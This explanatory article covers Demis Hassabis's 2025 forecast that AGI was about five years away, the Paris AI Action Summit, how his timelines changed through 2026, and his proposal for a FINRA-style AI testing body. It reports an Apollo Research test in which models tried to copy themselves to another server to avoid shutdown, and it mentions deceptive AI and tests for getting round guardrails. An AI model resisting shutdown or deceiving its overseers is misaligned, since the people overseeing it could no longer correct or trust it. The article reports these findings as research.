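# Demis Hassabis's February 2025 forecast in Paris that AGI was about five years away

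## The Paris summit and its turn away from safety

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. He led it until August 2026, when, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins with an AI model, AlphaFold2. On 9 February 2025, in Paris, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, was perhaps five years away. The AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, opened at the Grand Palais the next day. It was the third in a series that had initially focused on the dangers of AI, but by the time Hassabis spoke,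 its French hosts had largely shifted the focus to other topics.

### What Bletchley Park and Seoul had agreed

The British government held the first meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023, for about 100 people. It covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union reached what the UK government (2023) called a world-first agreement on the technology's risks and opportunities. They accepted that AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by Alice Chambers in Technology Record). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also assigned "a particularly strong responsibility" to the companies that build frontier systems and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

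The declaration was not binding, but it came with some practical arrangements, which a minister set out in a statement to the UK Parliament. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and study their risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a report on the state of the science. A handful of companies promised to let governments test new models before release.

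At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including American and Chinese firms, went further by signing voluntary commitments to define risk thresholds and evaluate their models against them. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability (such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon) at which a company would judge the risk intolerable without further safeguards. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit.

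Earlier summits had therefore left Paris a fairly definite job, to review the frameworks, ask where the missing ones were and build on the promises. Delegates also had Bengio's finished report to discuss, the *International AI Safety Report*, which he and about 100 other experts had published on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD backed it as a counterpart to the UN's scientific assessments of climate change.

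According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the organisers left the companies' follow-up out of the programme, and the report was discussed at a side event. Many of the companies had done what they promised. But Laura Caroli noted in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that none of them presented its framework at the summit and that they used their time to show new products.

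### Why the hosts changed the subject

In July 2024, seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the French government had made frontier risks a lower priority in favour of openness and innovation. After the summit, the Stanford scholar Rob Reich gave three causes for the change in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). The first was French ambition to show that Europe could do more than regulate American companies. The second was the open-source movement, whose members want developers to release models for anyone to use and modify. The third was DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that in January 2025 released a model rivalling OpenAI's o1, at what Reich called a fraction of the cost.

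Pouget's date means that DeepSeek cannot have started France's turn away from safety, but it made AI development feel more like a race. If a small Chinese company could come that close to the American leaders, European governments could imagine catching up too. They could also imagine what it would mean to be the only ones who did not.

The organisers had their own reason for broadening the agenda, which had little to do with the AI race. Anne Bouverot, the former telecoms executive whom President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of the preparations, thought the Bletchley Park summit had treated one class of danger as the whole subject. She kept safety as one of five themes, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Some researchers had made the same complaint in 2023. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was at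 Bletchley Park, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that talk of existential risk drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. This last point fits Bletchley Park better than Seoul, where the companies took on quite specific tasks. On this view, biased algorithms, lost jobs and the electricity use of data centres are harms that people already suffer or soon will, while most of the world has no say in the technology and little share in its benefits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned the summit of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

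Bouverot's opening address appears milder in Xinhua's report than in her critics' accounts. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, says she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* gives much the same account. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily as *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), quotes her as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI, a sentence that does not mention existential risk. She used nearly the same phrase about demystifying the technology for the public in her introduction to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

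The critics reported an interpretation as if it were a quotation, but the interpretation had some basis. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Before the summit, Bouverot had told an interviewer that there was no evidence at present of AI escaping human control, and had described the mood around Bletchley Park as "a bit of a science fiction moment". The first claim was disputable even then. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that several leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown. The attempts failed and the scenario was artificial, so the experiment hardly proves that loss of control is near, but it is some evidence.

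### Two days at the Grand Palais

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris for the summit on 10 and 11 February, which Macron co-chaired with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. The clearest result of the programme's public-benefit side was Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* put its initial funding at $400 million, from the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation, among others. Its founders want to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools and develop ways of measuring AI's social and environmental effects. Bouverot's favourite example of what public data can do was Hassabis's AlphaFold, which his team could train only because biologists had spent decades depositing their findings in an open database.

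A smaller project, ROOST, started with $27 million for free online safety tools. The tools are for tasks such as detecting child abuse material, a very different concern from the catastrophic risks discussed at the Bletchley Park summit.

The more prominent announcements were about investment. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, his speech closing the first day, Macron (2025) confirmed €109 billion of private money for AI in France and said this matched recent American plans relative to the size of the two economies. He based his pitch to investors on France's electricity, adapting Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, most of its power is nuclear and low in carbon, and the government had found 35 sites ready for data centres.

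Macron's salesmanship reflected a worry about decline. He said that France and Europe wanted to speed up and narrow the gap, that Europeans were "most of the time too slow", and that the summit should be "a wake-up call for our European strategy". He proposed simplifying rules and running approvals the way France had run the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. He still promised to keep protecting copyright, human creativity and children, and left "smart regulation" to the heads of government the next day. Caroli noted that his list omitted fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been the basis of the EU's approach since 2020.

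Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's boss, spoke the same day. People remembered his line "The biggest risk could be missing out", from *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai 2025). He supported it with an example from his childhood in Chennai, where his family waited five years for a telephone. Until it came, asking about his mother's blood tests could mean a four-hour round trip to the hospital, only to be told "come back tomorrow". His argument implies that delay also harms people, most of them poor. He added that wide access to AI was becoming affordable, because the price of using models had fallen by 97% in 18 months, from four dollars to 13 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

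It is a good argument against keeping useful tools from people, but less clearly one against testing the most powerful models before release, and Pichai did not present it that way. He wanted policy to address risks without stifling progress, to fill gaps in existing law before adding new laws, and to be consistent across countries. The risks he named were inaccuracy, deepfakes, disruption of work, energy demand and the digital divide. He did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, although Hassabis, the head of his AI laboratory, was in the room and had just told reporters that AGI might be five years off.

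Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the United States on 11 February, was the bluntest. He said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also argued that restrictions favour incumbents, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance and a start-up often cannot. He said that under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, smaller firms face either endless legal bills or the risk of huge fines, so some block European users. He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police what governments consider misinformation.

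Vance asked for international regimes that foster AI "rather than strangles it" and said that America wanted partners, so he was not rejecting every international rule. His examples weaken his case as a reply to Bletchley Park. Both laws he named deal with privacy and online content, whereas the commitments companies made at Seoul were voluntary and concerned a few frontier developers. They would have barely affected a start-up building an application on another company's model. His argument applies more directly to broad legislation such as the EU's AI Act.

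Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", and announced €50 billion from the Commission's new InvestAI initiative to add to €150 billion pledged by a group of European companies and investors. The Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology, but Washington and Brussels both wanted to build faster. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found the mood very different from that of the earlier summits, and that his colleagues said government leaders asked more in private meetings about getting data centres than about safety.

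### The Paris statement and the two refusals

The summit closed with a short, non-binding declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the organisers issued on the letterhead of the Élysée, the French presidency. The signatories named six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, "safe, secure and trustworthy"
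- innovation without concentration of the market
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance

The concrete undertakings were fewer. Caroli lists a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, more work on environmental impact and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. She also writes that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents. That is too strong, because the word appears in the second priority, but the text lacks any substantial commitment on safety, as the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* points out.

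Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories. Climate Action, an environmental outlet, counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, about twice as many as signed at Bletchley Park. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

Washington gave no immediate reason. Axios had reported on the opening day that the Americans were unlikely to accept the draft, which dated partly from the Biden administration. According to Caroli, they disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre says they also objected to its mentions of existential risk and a role for the UN. If that is right, the government whose signature the drafters most needed pressed them to say less about catastrophic risk and still did not sign.

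A British government spokesperson, by contrast, told the Financial Times that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into "harder questions around national security". A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest, and that it was joining other initiatives and would keep working with France. The criticism of the text is fair enough, since the declaration does not specify who should do what about a dangerous model.

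Defenders of the refusal can also argue that Britain gave up almost nothing by staying out. The statement created no obligations, and refusing to sign avoided an early quarrel with a new American administration whose goodwill Britain needed on trade and defence. Neither spokesperson offered this as a reason. The refusal mainly hurt Britain's image, because the country that had started the summits over catastrophic risk now appeared to side with a government that had come to Paris to talk about something else. Within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

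## What Hassabis said about AGI, and how the forecast has held up

### A remark at a Google event

Hassabis made the forecast on Sunday, 9 February 2025, at an event Google hosted in Paris on the eve of the summit. He thought the industry was close to AGI and said "maybe we are only, you know, perhaps 5 years or something away". The remark appears in the second half of *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*, NBC Miami's reprint of a CNBC report. The article is mainly about the Chinese start-up, whose model Hassabis praised as "extremely good engineering" while denying that it contained any new science.

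In that sentence, Hassabis hedged a single number with "maybe", "perhaps" and "or something", but gave no probability. CNBC's subheading dropped all three hedges ("AGI 5 years away"). He defined AGI exactly, as having "all the cognitive capabilities humans have". Later that week he explained that he used this standard because the human mind is the only known general intelligence. A model that outdoes professors in mathematics but cannot learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does would not meet it. He added that "society needs to get ready for that", by which he meant spreading the benefits widely and reducing some of the risks.

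He gave a more careful version on 12 February, the day after Vance's speech, in a conversation with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, moderated. Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026) has the transcript. Amodei expected a system at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis thought AGI would take a little longer, with "maybe a 50% chance in five years", or "perhaps by the end of the decade".

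This is the version to use when scoring the forecast. It gives even odds that AGI will exist by about 2030, so the absence of AGI then would refute CNBC's subheading but not Hassabis's forecast. The deadline is still imprecise, because five years from that day is February 2030, while the decade ends in December 2029 or December 2030, depending on how one counts.

In the same conversation, he called AI "overhyped in the near term" and underappreciated over the medium to longer term. The first claim seemed odd because he had just given AGI even odds of arriving within five years. He returned to the remark in March at a Google event in London. According to Digitpatrox's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, he said that by near-term hype he had meant the idea that AI would solve everything in the next couple of years, and that AGI was "still quite a few years away".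 The remark is consistent with his forecast if "near term" means about two years.

### His dates from 2023 to October 2026

Hassabis usually gives his AGI forecasts as a number of years from the day he speaks, so "five years" means a later date each time he repeats it. The table converts his estimates into calendar years.

| When he spoke | His estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | a few years, maybe within a decade | by 2033 |
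| 2024 | 50% chance within ten years | even odds by 2034 |
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| February 2025, Paris | perhaps five years; 50% chance in five years | even odds by about 2030 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | "same kind of timeline", but also five to ten years | about 2030, or 2031–2036 |
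| April 2026 | very good chance within five years | by 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis made his largest revision before Paris. His 2023 estimate, which Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, was too vague to be very informative. In 2024, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind chief doesn't see AI reaching its limits anytime soon*, he put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50%. He had shortened his estimate by 23 January 2025, when Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, quoted him as saying that AGI was "probably three to five years away". In Paris he gave a 50% chance of AGI within five years, the far end of that range.

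Hassabis's estimate grew longer after Paris, although the first increase may partly reflect how his words were reported. On 17 March, as quoted in Newsio's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (2025), a repost of another CNBC report, he said that over the next five to ten years many missing capabilities would "start coming to the fore" and "we'll start moving towards" AGI. Strictly, this predicts progress towards AGI but gives no date for reaching it. Reporters still treated it as a date, and Burleigh's (2025) headline, *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, used only the lower end of the range.

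His December forecast did not have that ambiguity. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes him as saying "I think we're like 5 to 10 years away". His reason was that he suspected AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as important as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By that estimate, the date he had given even odds in Paris was about the earliest AGI could arrive.

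A month later, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Minton Beddoes reminded him of the 50% estimate and asked whether he stood by it. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the forum's transcript. Later in the session he mentioned "my timelines of five to ten years away". The two statements don't quite agree, because an even chance of AGI by 2030 leaves at most a 50% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2036. He probably doesn't have one exact distribution in mind and was using round numbers to mean that AGI will come soon, though later than Amodei thinks.

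During 2026 he moved back towards the Paris date and then said AGI could come earlier. In April he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Asked whether that was closer than he used to think, he said "Not really" (transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*). In May he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* attributed this change to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He said people could now see agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, working. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes a talk at Stanford in which he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

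In October he told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He had brought his date forward by roughly a year in the four months or so since the summer. The new window runs from October 2028 to October 2029, which is only four to 16 months earlier than the February 2030 date implied by his Paris remark. It also lies entirely inside the range he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025. Over 21 months, Hassabis moved his date out by some years and then brought it back to roughly where it had been.

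His reasons for changing his mind are less clear. He said in 2024, in December 2025 and again at Davos that "one or two" breakthroughs were missing, so the obstacle he named was not shrinking until at least early 2026. A Chinese account of the October interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, as one reason for the new estimate. Isomorphic reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how a drug molecule binds to a protein, and it planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. If that was a reason, it is a weak one, because the software does one kind of task and the open question about AGI is generality.

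Hassabis told Axios in May that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "foothills of the singularity", so that governments and economists would prepare faster. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. His choice of terms does not prove that he also distorts his forecast dates, but it is a reason to put more weight on the odds he gave in Paris, where he was questioned beside a rival with a shorter forecast, than on a range from a magazine profile.

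### What the absence of AGI says so far

Nearly 22 months after the Paris remark, no system meets Hassabis's definition. A rough calculation shows that this is only weak evidence against his forecast.

Take the 50% chance as running to the end of 2030, and suppose, purely for illustration, that it is spread at a constant yearly rate from February 2025. That period is about 5.9 years long. The chance of still having no AGI after *t* years is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/5.9, which works out at an 11% chance of arrival in each year that begins without it. By the start of December 2026, 1.8 years have gone by:

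- chance of no AGI by now: 0.5^(1.8/5.9) ≈ 81%
- chance that it would have arrived already: 100% − 81% = 19%
- chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, given that it has not yet: (50% − 19%) / 81% ≈ 38%

Someone who fully accepted the Paris odds would have given an 80% chance that AGI would not have arrived by now. A sceptic who gave AGI a 1% chance each year would have put that chance at about 98%. Someone who found the two views equally believable in February 2025 should now favour the sceptic only slightly, by about 55 to 45.

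Assuming a constant rate is probably unfair to Hassabis. He believes that some inventions have to come first, which would put most of the probability in the later years and make the lack of AGI in 2026 even less informative. Still, the odds of AGI by a fixed date should fall as time passes without it. In August 2026, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, Hassabis still gave AGI by 2030 roughly a 50% chance, while a constant rate would have lowered it to about 40%. Repeating his Paris odds therefore meant that he had become somewhat more optimistic, two months before he said so to The Wall Street Journal.

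### Progress by his own tests

The abilities of AI systems are better evidence about the forecast than the time that has passed, which settles little. Hassabis said in advance what he would look for, which makes his forecast easier to check than most.

Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis in Paris what to watch for over the next year, and he named agentic systems, which he expected to "come into their own" and spread from niche uses into everyday life. He was right about programming. By January 2026, some of Amodei's engineers had told him they no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model produced. Hassabis was a bit early on everyday use. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, described the most talked-about assistant that winter, the open-source OpenClaw, as useful but brittle and a security risk for anyone who gave it access to their email.

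His standards for AGI itself are harder. In the January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz he listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) among the things models lacked. He then set out two broader requirements. An AGI should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, whereas existing models were strong in some areas and "surprisingly weak" in others. It should also invent scientific hypotheses, not only prove existing ones. He has not changed these requirements since. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the October interview, gives consistent thinking and original ideas as what would separate AGI from current models.

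Consistency matters more than it may seem because small errors compound over a long plan. Hassabis made this point in London in March 2025 when discussing world models, which simulate an environment so that an AI can plan in it. He said that if such a model is wrong 1% of the time, the plan may be no better than a coin toss after 50 to 100 steps. That is roughly correct if every step has to be right and nothing corrects a mistake. At that error rate, a plan of 50 steps succeeds 60% of the time and one of 100 steps 37%. A system can therefore do very well on single questions and still do badly on long tasks.

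Hassabis acknowledged in the spring of 2026 that models still fell short of this standard. He considered consistency one of the unsolved problems, according to the summary of an interview by Kostov in *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, more than a year after he had complained to Kantrowitz that models were uneven. Early in 2026, Larsen similarly called the intelligence of current systems "jagged" because they are superhuman in the information they can draw on but may forget what a user discussed with them five minutes before.

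Kostov's summary also lists memory, an understanding of the physical world and continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends). In January Hassabis had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". People use this ability every day, as in the earlier example of the new employee.

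Hassabis has proposed testing for invention with what he calls the Einstein test, in which a system is trained only on what physicists knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, to see whether it makes the discovery. He has described the test in two forms. In Aperture's (2026) notes on his talks, the system learns the physics of 1901 and has to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. In Kanchwala's account, the system's knowledge stops at 1911 and it has to produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A simpler version uses Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with strategies that no human player had found. In the Stanford transcript published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis called those strategies novel but said there were higher levels of creativity, about which he asks, "Can it invent Go?"

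No system had passed by the spring of 2026, and the test would be hard to run fairly. Developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, leaving a small fraction of the text used to train a modern model. A failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. Judging a new game is no easier, since Hassabis wants one as beautiful as Go and there is no agreed measure of beauty.

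A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann published the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. If AGI meant outperforming the best human minds at their hardest work, this proof would be a strong reason to say it had arrived.

It counts for less by Hassabis's standard, which he had explained beforehand. He told Kantrowitz that he wanted systems that would form conjectures, "not just prove existing ones", and in Paris he hoped for one that would propose a conjecture worth having. At Davos he added that mathematics and programming would be among the first fields where AI succeeded, because a computer can check the answer, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction. Here Riemann had supplied the question and the answer could be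 checked, so Hassabis could be unimpressed without changing his standard.

Hassabis's distinction between proving and inventing is less clear than he suggests. A problem that goes unsolved for 167 years usually needs a new idea, and finding the right intermediate statement to prove means forming a conjecture. Although the proof does not show that a system could have thought of relativity, it makes it harder to believe that invention is a separate faculty that current methods cannot reach, and that belief was the main reason for his caution in Paris.

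Whether AGI is here therefore depends largely on the definition used. An expert council on AGI at the World Economic Forum uses a lower bar, a system that can do tasks that require human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. Larsen, who leads the council, said in early 2026 that some systems could already do this to some extent, though perhaps without the generality. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, had expected "meaningful evidence of AGI being in play in 2025". People who hold such views would probably consider the Paris forecast too cautious.

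Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is hard to meet because of the word "all". A system that lacks one ordinary human ability, such as learning on the job, falls short of it, however many famous problems the system solves. At Davos he made the definition stricter by counting robotics and other physical AI as part of AGI, which the phrase "cognitive capabilities" does not suggest. Robots have to be built and tested in the real world, and he said that hardware may limit how fast such systems improve. If he keeps physical AI in the definition, his date of 2028 or 2029 depends on hardware as well as on models.

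## His call for international standards, and what came of it

### The argument he made in Paris

Before the summit opened, Hassabis told Axios that he planned to spend much of his time in Paris looking for common ground between countries. If AGI was about five years away, as he forecast, governments had about that long to agree on international standards, meaning shared rules on how companies build, test and deploy advanced AI.

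Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, because a country trying to deny others a technological edge may make choices that harm humanity as a whole. He said rules only work if most nations agree to them, and that otherwise "you'll get nations competing".

Hassabis then turned to misuse, saying that companies would build powerful agentic systems because they would be more useful economically and scientifically, but that these systems would also be "even more powerful in the wrong hands". Open-source release makes misuse harder to prevent, because no single government can recall a model once anyone can download it. Hassabis defended open-source release, pointing out that Google had published the transformer and AlphaGo, but he had no answer to his own question of how to stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends".

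He concluded that the norms had to be international and that governments, companies, academics and civil society all had to help write them, "hopefully, in time". He did not say how they would do this, and he proposed no treaty, inspectors or list of tests.

The argument does not require most nations to agree, because only a few countries had companies that could train frontier AI in 2025. A deal between the United States and China would have achieved more than the 60 or so signatures on the Paris statement, but it was also the least likely deal. Hassabis said cooperation seemed "very difficult for the world to do", adding, "Just look at climate." He said there seemed to be less cooperation, which "doesn't bode well".

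Axios printed that remark twice. The first time was on 10 February, the summit's opening day, before anyone had refused to sign anything. The second was on 14 February, directly above the news that the United States and Britain had refused, which makes it look like his verdict on the outcome. He did comment after the refusals, telling the Guardian that worries such as deceptive AI, meaning systems that mislead the people in charge of them, were not "far-off or far-fetched". Pichai had left such dangers out of his speech.

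The comparison with climate is awkward for Hassabis. In April 2025 he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that he did not expect collective action on climate change to come quickly enough and was relying on new technology instead. With AI, the new technology is the source of the danger, so he was asking governments for a kind of cooperation he thought they had already failed to achieve on climate.

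### The weapons pledge and the race

On 4 February 2025, five days before the forecast, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, signed the company's blog post about its new principles. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had made Google pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. But by 2025, according to Perrigo, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, among others.

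Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also said open models such as DeepSeek's were nearly as good as the best private ones and available to anyone for any purpose, so withholding Google's models made less difference than before. He said DeepMind would concentrate on work it was unusually good at, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He maintained that its principles had not changed, because the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

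That last claim is hard to accept, because a company that weighs benefits can do whatever it judges worthwhile, including things a ban would have ruled out in advance. His first reason is more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with what he said in Paris. He warned there that rivalry between nations would make AI less safe, yet he gave rivalry as his reason for giving up a restraint. The episode could also support his call for international standards. If one company's promise lasts only until the world looks more threatening, there is a stronger case for rules that also bind its rivals.

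Critics could also ask why Hassabis did not slow down his own laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he called international cooperation "vitally needed" and gave minimum safety standards for deployment as an example. He said "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get this right, but it would take coordination. When Amodei said he too would prefer more time, Minton Beddoes told him, "you could just slow down." Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which he said would leave a contest that he and Hassabis could settle between themselves.

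This is a fair answer about speed, since a laboratory that stops alone mostly just falls behind its competitors. But it does not explain why a company should wait for an agreement before holding itself to stricter tests.

### From a general call to a plan

Hassabis repeated the call for more than a year without proposing a mechanism. He told Perrigo that standards should cover how companies build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. At the SXSW festival in London in June 2025, he said that cooperation was necessary because the technology crosses all borders, but "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", as reported in The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*. He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could adjust as the technology developed. He raised the subject again at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi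 in February 2026.

The American government's attitude changed that spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government test their powerful models. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. On 17 June he joined Trump, Altman and the G7 leaders for a working lunch on AI at Évian. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* opens with a photograph of Hassabis, Trump and Altman there.

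By 14 July, Hassabis had spent months briefing American and European officials and the heads of other laboratories. That day, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

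The AI version would work in these steps:

1. The body sets score thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Weaker models are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also gives the model agentic tasks and looks for deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
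4. If critical weaknesses appear after release, the developer works with the body to deal with them.
5. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months at first, and retires those that have become too easy.

At first the laboratories would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the developers, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. The work takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, so Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry. He told Axios that he envisaged a board with an independent majority, to limit the influence this funding would give the industry.

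The scheme would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could make passing them a condition of deployment in the American market. Hassabis did not say when this would happen or who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the first day. Kahn gives the review period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which makes 30 days the maximum.

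FINRA is a mixed precedent. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no risky brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had that power, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. An AI body would face the same temptation to go easy on the companies that fund it, and far fewer companies would share the cost.

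The plan addresses the objection that rivals will ignore any standard, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to pass the tests once they became mandatory. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries' regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government building a model for its own army does not need the American market. An American rule would also do little about people elsewhere who had downloaded an open model. That same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K3, that almost matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

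Hassabis had also changed his approach since Paris, where he had said that the rules must be international from the outset because otherwise nations would compete. He now proposed that one country write the first version, which he hoped would spur the others to reach a consensus. That is more practical than waiting for most of the world to agree, but it also gives other governments, especially China's, a reason to see the standards as American policy. In July Xi Jinping was promoting a Chinese alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

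### What the companies and the White House did instead

The proposal was well received in its first week. Altman called it "thoughtful", and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan that would put the SEC in charge. Hassabis hoped the body would be working "before year-end".

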